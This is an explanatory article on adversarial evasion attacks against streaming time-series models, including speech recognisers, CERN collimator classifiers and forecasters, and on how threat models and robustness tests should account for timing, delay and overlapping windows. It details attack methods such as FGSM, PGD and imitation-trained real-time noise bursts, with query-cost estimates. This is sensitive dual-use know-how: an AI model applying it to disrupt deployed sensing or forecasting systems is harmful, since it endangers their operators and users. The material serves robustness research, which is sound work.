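# Attacks on time-series and streaming models: what the attacker must know, and how robustness tests should reflect it

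## What are a streaming model, an adversarial perturbation and a threat model?

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as the samples of a sound recording, the readings of a sensor or the prices of a share. A streaming model is a machine-learning model that classifies or forecasts from such a series while the measurements are still arriving. Speech recognisers, industrial monitors and trading systems work this way. Like other neural networks, they can fail badly when someone makes small, deliberate changes to their input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes these changes as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters only the input to the finished model and not its training. Researchers developed most of the theory of evasion attacks on images, and the standard definitions still reflect this.

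### Three kinds of target

The target model (the model under attack) may make a single decision about a complete series. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, define such a classifier as a function from a series of T real values to a probability for each possible label. In one of their examples, from food inspection, a network uses a spectrograph of coffee beans to label them Robusta or the more valuable Arabica, and a slight change to the curve makes it label Robusta as Arabica. A model that decides once per series may still receive the series gradually. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a voice-command recogniser that receives a command sound by sound and bases its answer on the whole command.

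Other classifiers decide repeatedly. At each time step, the model labels a sliding window of the most recent W measurements. When the next measurement arrives, the oldest one drops out and the model decides again. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies such a classifier at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where bent crystals steer stray particles into an absorber when each crystal is at the correct angle. While a crystal turns, two monitors record beam losses, and a neural network classifies each window by whether the crystal is steering the particles properly, partly or not at all. Operators then use the resulting curve of probabilities to find the correct angle. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their time steps, so one altered measurement is an input to up to W decisions. Because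 operators follow the trend, an isolated wrong label does little harm, and the paper treats a run of only one wrong window as spurious.

A forecaster predicts future values instead of a label. It reads a lookback window of L past observations and predicts the next H, in the notation of *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026). Training usually minimises the mean squared error between predicted and actual values. The windows overlap here too. With L = 4 and H = 2, a series of ten observations yields five pairs of input and target, and the fourth observation appears in four of the five inputs. A forecaster has no label to flip, so evaluators measure an attack by how much it increases the error, and someone has to decide how large an increase counts as a success.

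### Perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an input x in order to make the model err. The standard formulation, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out for image classifiers, turns the search for δ into an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

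Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from y. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and the budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Su et al. use the same formula for forecasters, with squared error as the loss. Ismail Fawaz et al. and Gong et al. instead look for the smallest δ that changes the label.

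Three norms dominate the literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give plain definitions of them. The L0 norm counts the points that the attacker changed. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change at any single point. Take the five-point series (2.0, 2.5, 3.1, 2.8, 2.2) and two ways of perturbing it:

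| Perturbation δ | Perturbed series | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | (2.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.4, 2.2) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | (2.2, 2.3, 3.3, 3.0, 2.0) | 5 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

An L∞ budget of 0.25 rules out the perturbation in the upper row and allows the one in the lower row. An L0 budget of two points does the reverse. "Small" is therefore undefined until the evaluator names the norm, which is usually L∞ for forecasting models.

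Two properties of these norms matter more for time series than for pictures. First, the norms don't depend on order. Shuffling the five entries of δ leaves all three values unchanged, although a smooth bump and a jagged zigzag look quite different on an operator's screen. Second, the norms depend on the scale of the data. The CERN software rescales every window to mean zero and standard deviation one before passing it to the network. Fink and colleagues point out that an attack on the rescaled numbers can stay within its L∞ budget and still create a window that no physical signal could have produced, because the altered window no longer has the mean and standard deviation that every real window has after rescaling.

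*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) stresses that the maximum in the formula usually can't be computed exactly for a deep network. An attack can miss the most damaging perturbation, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Only a certificate, a proof covering every perturbation within the budget, rules out a better attack.

Robust accuracy, the usual summary figure, also depends on whether the test counts correct labels or unchanged labels. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 series correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 30 of those 80 and changes 10 of the other 20 from one wrong label to another. Robust accuracy is then 50% if the test counts correct labels and 60% if it counts unchanged ones. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input.

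### FGSM and PGD

Most attacks on time series are adapted from two methods for attacking image classifiers. Both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each measurement would raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, computes this gradient once and moves every measurement by the full budget in the harmful direction:

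$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explain its success with a linear model. If the output is a weighted sum of n measurements and the weights have average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn. With ε = 0.1 and m = 1, the shift is 0.5 for a series of five points and 50 for a series of five hundred, though no point moves by more than 0.1. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found results consistent with this when they attacked a network on 85 public datasets. Short series were harder to attack, and the dataset with the shortest series, at 24 points each, was the second hardest.

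Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of one large one. The attacker starts from a random perturbation within the budget, computes the gradient, moves each measurement by a small step α, cuts back any change that has grown beyond ε, and repeats:

$$\delta^{k+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{k}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta^{k}),y)\big)\Big).$$

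The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is the same loop without the random start. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label instead takes steps that reduce the loss for that label.

Iteration usually makes the attack stronger. On the 85 datasets, with ε = 0.1, FGSM cut the network's accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. Iteration also takes more computation, since every step needs another backward pass through the target model. To avoid this, *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network that produces perturbations in one go. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues describe FGSM as fast enough to generate adversarial series in real time, but this refers only to computing speed, because FGSM still takes its gradient over the complete series, including the last measurement.

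### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the kind of attacker a robustness claim covers. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. For streams, it helps to split capabilities further into access, timing and budget.

The attacker's goal may be untargeted, where any error will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a specific one. The difference matters at CERN, for example, where a false report of good alignment could end a scan at a poor angle, while a missed alignment requires a repeat scan. According to *INTARG* (2026), a paper on real-time attacks against regression models, attackers may want to steer a forecaster's predictions or bias them systematically, as well as simply degrade them.

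Knowledge means what the attacker knows about the model, its training data and any defence. White-box access means knowing the architecture and weights, which lets the attacker compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD need. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data. NIST uses "black-box" for an attacker with little or no knowledge, and "gray-box" for anything in between. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation on Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works.

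An attacker without the weights may still have query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Some systems return a score for each label, which the attacker can use to estimate gradients, while others return only the label. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the label. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and shrinks the perturbation step by step, checking each time that the answer stays wrong.

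An attacker can also compute a perturbation without using the target. They train a surrogate, which is their own model for the same task, compute a white-box attack on it and then use the resulting perturbation against the target. The perturbation transfers if it also works on the target. Baronov and colleagues attribute transfer to the similar gradient directions of models trained for the same task, which suggests that a surrogate works best when it has the same training data as the target and a similar architecture.

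Access also includes what the attacker can change. Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers commonly assume, often without saying so, that the attacker can edit the model's input directly, like the pixels of an image file. An attacker who plays noise into a room can't edit the input directly.

Timing specifies which measurements the attacker has seen when they commit to a change, and how long that change takes to reach the model. The budget limits the size of the perturbation, the number of points it changes or the number of attempts.

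Published threat models rarely specify all of this. *MorphStrata* (2026), a paper on defending forecasters by switching between models, describes its attacker in one sentence, as a white-box attacker who adds a perturbation within an L∞ budget to maximise the forecasting loss. This gives the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the size of the change, but not the timing. The problem predates work on streams. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) surveyed attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* and found that the threat models were hard to compare because so few papers formally defined what attackers know.

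### What the image setting takes for granted

A threat model can safely leave timing unspecified when the input is a photograph, because the attacker has the finished file and can alter any part of it. Gong and colleagues note that most existing attacks require the attacker to observe the entire input and be free to modify all of it. On a stream, part of the input has already passed and the rest does not exist yet.

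The formula also contains y, the correct answer. An attacker can easily label a picture of a cat, and one who lacks the label can use the model's own prediction instead, as Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did. In forecasting, y is the true future values, and even the white-box attacker in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check (2025)*, a study of attacks on energy forecasting, works without them. If the attacker substitutes the model's own forecast, the squared error is zero and so is its gradient, so FGSM would return no perturbation. PGD can avoid this problem with its random start.

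Image attackers also don't have to limit their computing time. *ROOM* (2022), a paper on attacks under time limits, attributes this to the assumption that attackers prepare their noise offline, which makes execution time secondary. Gong and colleagues, for example, cite one method that needs about an hour to craft a single adversarial speech sample.

Finally, an attacker with a stored image and a copy of the model can try many times in private and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues, for example, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points per image to map the loss around individual images. But a speaker gives a voice command only once, so an attacker who misjudges the noise cannot go back and play it differently.

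## How does a streaming input change what an attacker can do?

An attacker on a stream has to choose each piece of the perturbation before seeing the piece of input it will land on. Gong and colleagues write this as a constraint. If x₁, …, xₙ is the input and r_t is the change added to point t, then

$$r_t=\begin{cases} g(x_1,\dots,x_{t-d-1}) & \text{if } d+1<t\le n\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

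Here g is the attacker's rule for turning past input into a perturbation, and d is the delay, counted in points, while the attacker processes the data and emits the perturbation. FGSM and PGD violate the constraint because they need the complete series.

### What the delay costs

In a one-second voice command of 16,000 samples, a delay of 0.01 seconds lasts 160 samples. Once the attacker has heard 8,000 samples, the earliest sample for which they can still choose the noise is number 8,161. They haven't yet heard samples 8,001 to 8,160, but it is already too late to choose the noise for them.

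| Samples heard | Samples the attacker can still change | Share of the clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (10%) | 1,761 to 16,000 | 89% |
| 8,000 (50%) | 8,161 to 16,000 | 49% |
| 14,400 (90%) | 14,561 to 16,000 | 9% |
| 15,840 (99%) | none | 0% |

With a delay of 160 samples, this attacker loses the use of only about 1% of the clip. A half-second delay would cripple the attack, because even the noise on the last sample could depend on the first 7,999 samples at most, and nothing in the second half of the word would influence the attack.

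Computing speed limits how short the delay can be. At 16,000 samples per second, a new sample arrives every 62.5 microseconds, which is faster than Gong and colleagues' network can produce decisions, so they have it compute 0.01 seconds of noise at a time. Batching can make the attacker's information older than the delay alone implies. If the attacker computes the noise for samples 8,161 to 8,320 in one step after receiving sample 8,000, the noise on sample 8,320 is based on input that is 320 samples old, although the constraint would have allowed input up to sample 8,159.

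### Observing against acting

Gong and colleagues describe a trade-off for the attacker between observation and action. To add noise to the whole command, the attacker must plan it before the speaker starts, without knowing what the command will be. As the speaker talks, the attacker learns more of the command but has less of it left to change, and by the end can't change any of it.

Waiting helps an attacker only if the input so far helps predict the best perturbation for later input. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with a two-point series, x₁ and x₂. The clean inputs form two clusters, and to cross the decision boundary the attacker must raise x₂ for one cluster and lower it for the other. The value of x₁ shows which cluster the input belongs to. If the clusters are equally common, an attacker who picks a direction in advance is right half the time, while one who waits to see x₁ is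 always right and loses only the chance to change x₁.

Information is spread unevenly through real speech, and silence at the start of a recording contains almost none. In one of Gong and colleagues' trials, the attacker's estimate of the best timing settled only after half of the speech had passed, when the attacker had already sent three of the five noise bursts.

### The attack as a decision problem

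The same constraint can be recast in the language of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Gong and colleagues treat the attack as a partially observable decision process, meaning that the agent acts repeatedly without seeing the full state of its surroundings. Its parts are as follows:

- The observation at time t is the input so far, (x₁, …, x_t).
- The action at time t is the choice of r_{t+d+1}, the next perturbation that the attacker can still decide.
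- The state is hidden. It could be, for example, the current probability that the attack will succeed, which each action raises or lowers in a way the attacker doesn't know.
- The reward comes once, at the end. It is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not, minus a penalty m(r) for how noticeable the perturbation was.

Suppose the penalty is 0.2. A successful attack earns 0.8, a failed one earns −0.2 and not attacking earns 0, so attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20%. That threshold depends entirely on the scale of m, so whoever sets up the problem must decide how much detection risk a success is worth.

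Gong and colleagues train their attacker to imitate an offline attack, because a single reward after thousands of actions doesn't show which actions helped. They reject giving it intermediate rewards because the target model's predictions are unreliable when it receives only part of the input. To compute such a reward after half a second, the attacker could feed the first 8,000 samples, noise included, into a copy of the model and check whether its confidence in the original label has dropped. But two of the ten commands in their experiment are "on" and "off", which begin with similar vowels. Halfway through "off", confidence may be low because the consonant is missing, so a perturbation that looks effective at that point may do nothing to the complete word.

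The problem is milder for models that decide at every step, since each full window is a complete input and its label is a real output. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar et al., 2023) uses this in an attack that changes only the newest measurement at each step, searching for the smallest change that makes the model mislabel the current window. If no change within the remaining budget works, the attack leaves the measurement alone and saves the budget for later. The strategy is greedy because it ignores how the current change will affect later windows.

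### Missed chances do not return

On a stream, the attacker usually can't revise input that has already reached the model, whereas PGD can revise the whole perturbation at every step. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues call this transiency in *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021). Their example is an attacker who sits between a car's sensors and its controller. The attacker must irrevocably decide whether to attack each item as it passes, and can't return to an item they skipped or failed on.

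An attacker can therefore make up for an early mistake only by changing later points. Gong and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could learn to recognise such a mistake and adjust.

Whether an attacker can change old measurements depends on what they control. Someone who plays noise into a room can't change measurements already taken, but someone who can alter the window itself each time the model reads it could change the same measurement repeatedly. Kumar and colleagues analyse one threat model in which the attacker perturbs each measurement once, and another in which the attacker may perturb it afresh in every window where it appears. The second model includes the first, because the attacker can always repeat the same value.

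### One change, many windows

Overlapping windows further constrain an attacker who can perturb each measurement only once, because the same altered value must work in every window that contains it. With a window of three, the measurement v₃ is the newest value in (v₁, v₂, v₃), the middle value in (v₂, v₃, v₄) and the oldest in (v₃, v₄, v₅). A method borrowed from image attacks treats each window as a separate input and may produce three different values for v₃.

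For example, a forecaster might use the last three measurements to predict the next one as 3 × newest − 3 × middle + oldest, which continues a quadratic curve. The attacker may change each measurement by at most 0.1 and wants every forecast to be as high as possible. The table below shows what happens to v₃.

| Window | Weight on v₃ | Best change for this window alone | Effect on the forecast | Effect of one shared change of +0.1 |
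|---|---|---|---|---|
| (v₁, v₂, v₃) | 3 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| (v₂, v₃, v₄) | −3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| (v₃, v₄, v₅) | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | +0.7 | +0.1 |

Over a long stream, an attacker who could perturb each window separately would raise every forecast by 0.7. If each measurement must have the same value in every window that contains it, the attacker can raise the average forecast by at most 0.1.

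The effect of this constraint depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who doesn't care whether the forecasts are too high or too low can alternate changes of +0.1 and −0.1 along the stream. All three terms of the forecast then push the same way in every window, and the forecasts shift by 0.7, alternately up and down. For this forecaster, sharing perturbations between windows greatly weakens an attack that steers predictions but doesn't weaken one that only disrupts them. A neural network doesn't weight its inputs in this fixed way, so the difference between the two attacks may be less clear.

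Su and colleagues tested the constraint on four neural forecasters with a lookback of 96 steps, so most measurements appear in 96 windows. The attacker could change each value by up to 10%. To make standard attacks comply, the researchers ran each one on every window separately, then picked one of the resulting perturbations at random for each timestamp. Their own method adds up the gradients from all the windows containing a measurement before deciding how to change it. On data from electricity transformers, PGD, a standard attack, raised the mean squared error by 4.6% on average, while their method raised it by 10.9%. On electricity consumption data, the increases were 5.4% and 25.7%.

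So planning for all the windows together helps a lot, although the comparison probably overstates the benefit because random picking is a crude way to adapt the other attacks. The results also don't show what a real-time attacker could achieve, because the attacker can see the future. The sum for one measurement includes gradients from windows that end up to 95 steps later, and the loss uses the true future values. Su and colleagues do enforce consistency between windows, and Fink and colleagues define consistent attacks at CERN in a similar way: from one window to the next, only the new data point and its perturbation may differ.

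Overlap also helps the attacker, because one altered measurement can damage many predictions. This is why the bound on the loss of average performance in Kumar and colleagues' guarantee includes a factor of w, the window length.

### Attackers who watch the output

The attackers described so far react only to the input. If a model publishes a label or a forecast at every step, an attacker may also see how the model responded to earlier changes to the input.

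Researchers have studied this situation closely for streaming algorithms, which summarise a long stream in little memory, for example by estimating how many distinct items have appeared. Many of these algorithms rely on random choices. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) notes that most work in the field concerns what it calls the "oblivious" setting, where the stream may be as difficult as possible but does not depend on the algorithm's random choices. An adaptive adversary instead chooses the stream as it goes along. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a game. In each round, the adversary picks the next item using all earlier items and answers, then the algorithm processes the item and publishes a new answer. The adversary wins if it forces a wrong answer at any point.

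Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, give a simple example of how much adaptation can achieve. An algorithm keeps each incoming number with some fixed probability, so that the kept numbers form a representative sample. The adversary starts with 0.5 and watches whether the algorithm keeps it. After a kept number they move up, and after a dropped number they move down, always to the midpoint of the remaining range:

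1. The algorithm keeps 0.5, so the range becomes 0.5 to 1.
2. It drops 0.75, so the range becomes 0.5 to 0.75.
3. It keeps 0.625, so the range becomes 0.625 to 0.75.
4. It drops 0.6875.

The kept numbers, 0.5 and 0.625, are the two smallest because every new number lies above everything kept so far and below everything dropped. However long the game lasts, the sample consists of the smallest numbers in the stream. If an oblivious adversary instead writes down ten distinct numbers in advance, and the algorithm keeps each with probability one half, the probability of such a sample is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

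A practical weakness of the attack is that after a hundred rounds the numbers differ by only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is far too small for any sensor to measure. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also cite work showing that random sampling withstands adaptive adversaries quite well if the sample is slightly larger.

Outputs can also reveal a fixed secret. Another algorithm that Woodruff and Zhou discuss estimates the squared length of a long vector. It assigns a secret sign, +1 or −1, to each coordinate, keeps the signed sum of the coordinates and reports the square of that sum. In a simplified version of their attack, the adversary adds 1 to each coordinate in turn and undoes the addition if the estimate falls. With 1,000 coordinates, about 500 additions remain, all to coordinates with the same secret sign. The true squared length is then about 500, but the algorithm reports about 250,000.

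A neural network's unknown weights are also a fixed secret, so watching its outputs could help an attacker who doesn't have them. But the analogy has limits. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues point out that deterministic streaming algorithms are automatically robust because their guarantees hold for every possible input. Most trained networks are also deterministic but have no such guarantee, and adversarial examples exist whether or not anyone watches the output. An attacker who has a copy of a deterministic model and sees all its input can calculate every output, so watching them adds nothing. Outputs matter to an attacker who lacks the weights, sees only part of the input or faces a model that makes random choices.

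### Why the best offline attack is at least as strong

We can make one comparison by logic alone to see how much the timing constraint weakens an attacker. Suppose that an offline and a real-time attacker have the same knowledge of a deterministic model f and the same budget, and let B be the set of perturbations within that budget. Suppose also that the attack is open-loop, meaning that the attacker's actions don't affect the clean input x.

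The real-time attacker applies the rule g to x as it arrives and ends up with a particular list of changes, r(x) = (r₁, …, rₙ), which lies in B. The offline attacker has the whole of x. They can apply g to its first point, then to its first two points, and so on, and write down exactly the same list. So r(x) is one of the offline attacker's options, and their best option is at least as good:

$$\max_{\delta\in B} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\;\ge\; L\big(f(x+r(x)),y\big).$$

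This holds for every input, and therefore also on average. So if no perturbation in B changes the label of x, no open-loop real-time attack within the same budget can change it either. A certificate that covers all of B therefore also covers these attacks.

By the same reasoning, a shorter delay never hurts a real-time attacker, because an attacker with a delay of 160 samples can ignore the newest data and act like one with a delay of 320. A universal perturbation, which is the same for every input, corresponds to a rule g that ignores its input. It therefore can't beat the best real-time attack if it leaves the first d + 1 points unchanged, as Gong and colleagues' formula requires.

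The proof doesn't establish how large the gap is. For the quadratic forecaster above, the same changes raise the forecasts most whatever the measurements are, so an attacker gains nothing from seeing the input, including future measurements. In the example with two clusters, the best change to x₂ depends on x₁, and an attacker with a fixed plan fails half the time. The size of the gap depends on how much the best perturbation varies between inputs and how early the attacker can infer it from the input.

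### Where the ordering fails

The inequality compares a real-time attack with the best perturbation in B, which a practical offline algorithm may not find. When Su and colleagues forced the perturbations from one offline method, Bayesian optimisation, to agree across windows, the attack lowered one forecaster's squared error on traffic data by 3.8%, making its forecasts more accurate than they were with no attack. When a real-time attack beats a particular offline attack under the same budget, it is probably because the offline attack was weak.

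An attacker without foresight can also do more damage than an offline attacker if their budgets differ. In the forecasting example, an attacker who may perturb v₃ afresh in every window raises each forecast by 0.7 without foresight. An offline attacker who sees the whole series but must use the same altered value for a measurement in every window raises forecasts by only 0.1 on average. A paper could accurately describe either attack as limited to 0.1 per value.

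Perturbation budgets that run over time raise a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues limit the average size of the perturbation over the whole stream, so an attacker can hold back until a critical moment, such as a car's approach to a stop sign. With an average limit of 0.1 over 100 steps, an offline attacker could use the entire budget of 10 at step 5. Their greedy attack keeps the running average within the limit at every step, so by step 5 it can have used at most 0.5. Mladenovic and colleagues instead count the number of items attacked. They compare their attacker with an ideal one who sees the whole stream first, and keep the comparison fair by letting both attack the same number of items.

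Random choices inside the model are another exception. An offline attacker who submits a finished input before the model makes those choices is an oblivious adversary. A real-time attacker who sees the outputs can respond to the choices as the model makes them. In the sampling example, the adaptive attacker always gets the skewed sample, while an attacker who submits a finished list of ten numbers gets it about 1% of the time.

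The proof also fails if the attacker's actions change the later input. Woodruff and Zhou describe a system that monitors internet traffic and, when it flags something suspicious, reroutes traffic or limits certain addresses, so what it flags affects the traffic it sees next. Similarly, a manipulated price can lead a trading model to buy, and the purchase moves the price again. An offline attacker who works from a recording then optimises against a stream that will not occur once the attack begins. To restore the ordering, the attacker would also need to know how the network or the market responds to each change.

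## How does an attacker learn to act in real time from an offline expert, and what must it know?

Gong and colleagues train their real-time attacker to imitate an offline attack, which they call the expert. The expert finds perturbations for thousands of complete recordings, and a neural network learns to predict the expert's solutions from only the beginning of each recording. In the live attack, this network controls when the attacker plays noise. The technique is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which uses the expert's solutions as the correct answers in ordinary supervised training.

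### From solved recordings to live noise

In the first phase, the expert receives a complete recording x and returns a complete perturbation r. The attacker turns these into training pairs, one for each time t. Each pair matches the input so far, (x₁, …, x_t), with r_{t+d+1}, the earliest part of the perturbation that a live attacker with delay d could still choose. The input in each pair contains only what a live attacker would have heard by time t, even though the expert used the whole recording to compute r.

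In the second phase, the attacker trains a network g on these pairs. If squared error measures the mistakes, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\big\|\,g_\theta(x^i_1,\dots,x^i_t)-r^i_{t+d+1}\,\big\|^2 ,$$

where i runs over the recordings. The network is recurrent, meaning that it reads its input step by step and carries a running summary forward. This suits an input that keeps growing, and it also saves work. A one-second command yields 16,000 pairs, but each observation is just the previous one plus one sample, so the network can process all of them in a single pass.

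In the third phase, the network reads live input and outputs its predictions. The expert isn't used then, so a slow expert delays only the preparation. If the expert takes an hour per recording, 20,000 recordings would take more than two years on a single machine.

### Choosing the expert

Besides the obvious criterion of success rate, Gong and colleagues give three others for choosing an expert. One is that the expert should allow extra constraints, partly because real equipment has limits, such as the frequencies a loudspeaker can play. Constraints can also make the expert's solutions easier to learn. For example, the attacker might bar the expert from changing anything before a certain time, so that the network always receives some input before it has to act.

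The second criterion is the knowledge an expert needs, which ranges from the target's gradients to its outputs alone.

Gong and colleagues also prefer a deterministic expert, because one that makes random choices may return different perturbations for the same recording, which leaves the network with no single target to learn. BIM, which has no random start, is a better expert than PGD by this standard.

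These criteria conflict. Random search methods are generally the easiest to constrain, according to Gong and colleagues, but they give inconsistent answers. A deterministic expert can also be hard to imitate. If noise at 0.2 seconds and noise at 0.8 seconds are almost equally effective, a tiny difference between two recordings might lead the expert to choose 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. A network that can't detect that difference gets contradictory training examples, as it would from a random expert.

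### Five bursts of noise

Gong and colleagues tested the method on a voice-command recogniser from an official TensorFlow example. It distinguishes ten commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", and labelled 88.7% of the validation recordings correctly. Their attacker aimed to change the predicted label to any other label. The attacker could submit unlimited recordings and see the predicted labels and confidence scores, but knew nothing about the model's architecture or weights. They consider this realistic because most advanced speech recognisers run in the cloud. Even an attacker with a copy of this recogniser couldn't easily compute gradients, because it passes the sound through a bank of filters before the neural network.

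The perturbation consisted of five 0.01-second bursts of noise, which together covered 5% of a one-second clip. Gong and colleagues chose short, loud bursts because very quiet noise would pose little threat over the air, and because a loudspeaker can't produce scattered single-sample clicks. The loudness was fixed, so a solution was just a list of five start times.

The expert is differential evolution, a random search method that *One Pixel Attack for Fooling* (2017) used to find single-pixel changes that mislead image classifiers. It combines candidate lists from a population into new ones and keeps those that most reduce the target's confidence in the original label. The expert sorts the start times within each list. This removes one source of ambiguity, since five identical bursts could otherwise appear in 120 different orders.

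Testing each candidate takes one query to the target. Gong and colleagues chose a population of 10 and 75 iterations to balance effort and consistency, and they ran the search on over 20,000 recordings. That would mean 750 queries per recording and about 15 million in total, but the true number could be five times higher, depending on how the software interprets the population setting. SciPy, a standard library for scientific computing, multiplies the setting by the number of parameters, so a list of five start times allows up to (75 + 1) × 10 × 5 = 3,800 queries, or 76 million for 20,000 recordings. Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, first divides the setting by the number of parameters, which keeps the population at 10. Gong and colleagues don't specify which convention their settings follow.

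They also ran the expert separately for noise amplitudes of 0.1 and 0.5, which doubled the queries needed to prepare both attackers. At 100 queries per second, 15 million queries take about 42 hours and 76 million about nine days. An attacker with a copy of the model could easily run that many, but "unlimited queries" is a much stronger assumption for a cloud service that charges for each request or limits the request rate.

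The trained network updates its five predicted start times every 0.01 seconds. The attacker plays each burst as soon as its predicted start time arrives or has already passed.

With noise at amplitude 1, the largest value in the recording format, the network changed the label of up to 43.5% of recordings, while the best offline expert reached 90.5%. At most noise levels the network had 30% to 50% of the expert's success rate, and it clearly beat random noise. Any changed label counts as a success, whether or not the original label was correct.

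The networks were less sensitive to loudness than the experts they learned from. The expert optimised for quiet noise did better at amplitudes below 0.23 and the other expert did better above that, but the two networks trained on their solutions differed much less. This helps a live attacker, who can't know exactly how loud the noise will be when it reaches the target's microphone.

### Why the network falls short of the expert

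The network might do worse than the expert because it has to act before the command is over, or because it can't reproduce the expert's solutions even with the full recording. Gong and colleagues separated these causes by measuring how far the start times of the network's bursts were from the expert's. The bursts it played were off by 0.1135 seconds on average. Its predictions after the complete recording, which came too late to use, were off by 0.1091 seconds. Having to act early added 0.0044 seconds, or about 4%.

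Gong and colleagues conclude that prediction is the main source of error, and they suggest making the expert more stable and improving the network. Their conclusion is convincing for the timing errors, because the predictions did not become much more accurate once the network had received the missing part of the command, as they should have if that part were the main obstacle.

The figures give less evidence about why the success rate was halved. A miss of 0.11 seconds is eleven times the length of a burst, but its effect depends on what is at the new position. Another run of the expert, with different random choices, might have put the burst there and done just as much damage. Or the new position might be a useless spot between two good ones. A more informative test would give the network the complete command before it places any of the five bursts, then count the changed labels. Gong and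 colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 43.5% and 90.5% comes from acting early.

An inconsistent expert can also make the disadvantage of acting early look smaller than it is. If the expert's choices are partly random, the network can't predict the random part even from the full command. With a more consistent expert, using the full recording instead of only its beginning might reduce the error by far more than 4%.

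More recently, Baronov and colleagues also trained a version of their perturbation network by imitation. They ran BIM once on each training series, stored the perturbations and trained the network to reproduce them by minimising squared error. The network reads the complete series before it produces a perturbation, so this is not a real-time attack, and any shortfall relative to BIM comes from learning alone.

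The results depended on the amount of training data. On the largest of the three datasets, with 613 training series, the best students nearly matched BIM. On the smallest, with 50, the best students kept most of BIM's success, while weaker ones lost a lot. On the third dataset, BIM was a weak teacher against one target model, changing only 11.3% of its labels, so the students had little to imitate.

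So students can come close to their teachers with far fewer examples than the 20,000 Gong and colleagues used. That fits the view that their random expert was hard to learn from, but the comparison is loose because Baronov and colleagues attacked classifiers with only two labels and could alter every point of the series.

They also describe the teacher's success rate as a hard upper limit for the student. This is true of a perfect copy, but an imperfect copy can do better than an imperfect teacher, as some of their own students did against two of the target models on the largest dataset.

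### When the expert sees too much

An expert with the whole recording bases its choices partly on sounds that the live attacker hasn't heard yet. Suppose that two commands begin with the same sound, and that the best time for a burst is 0.2 seconds in one and 0.8 seconds in the other. The network has heard only the shared beginning, and the two commands are equally common. It can reduce its training error most by predicting 0.5 seconds:

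| Predicted time | Squared error if the expert chose 0.2 | Squared error if the expert chose 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 s | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 s | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 |

Expected squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average of the expert's answers, given the audio it has received so far. Here that average is 0.5 seconds, a time the expert never chose, and a burst then may not affect either command. If the network always predicted 0.2 seconds, its training error would double, but it would be right half the time.

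New information may still arrive before the burst. If the commands become distinguishable at 0.4 seconds, the network can move its prediction to 0.8 seconds in time for the second command. For the first command, the prediction moves back to 0.2 seconds, which has already passed, so under Gong and colleagues' rule the attacker plays the burst immediately, 0.2 seconds too late.

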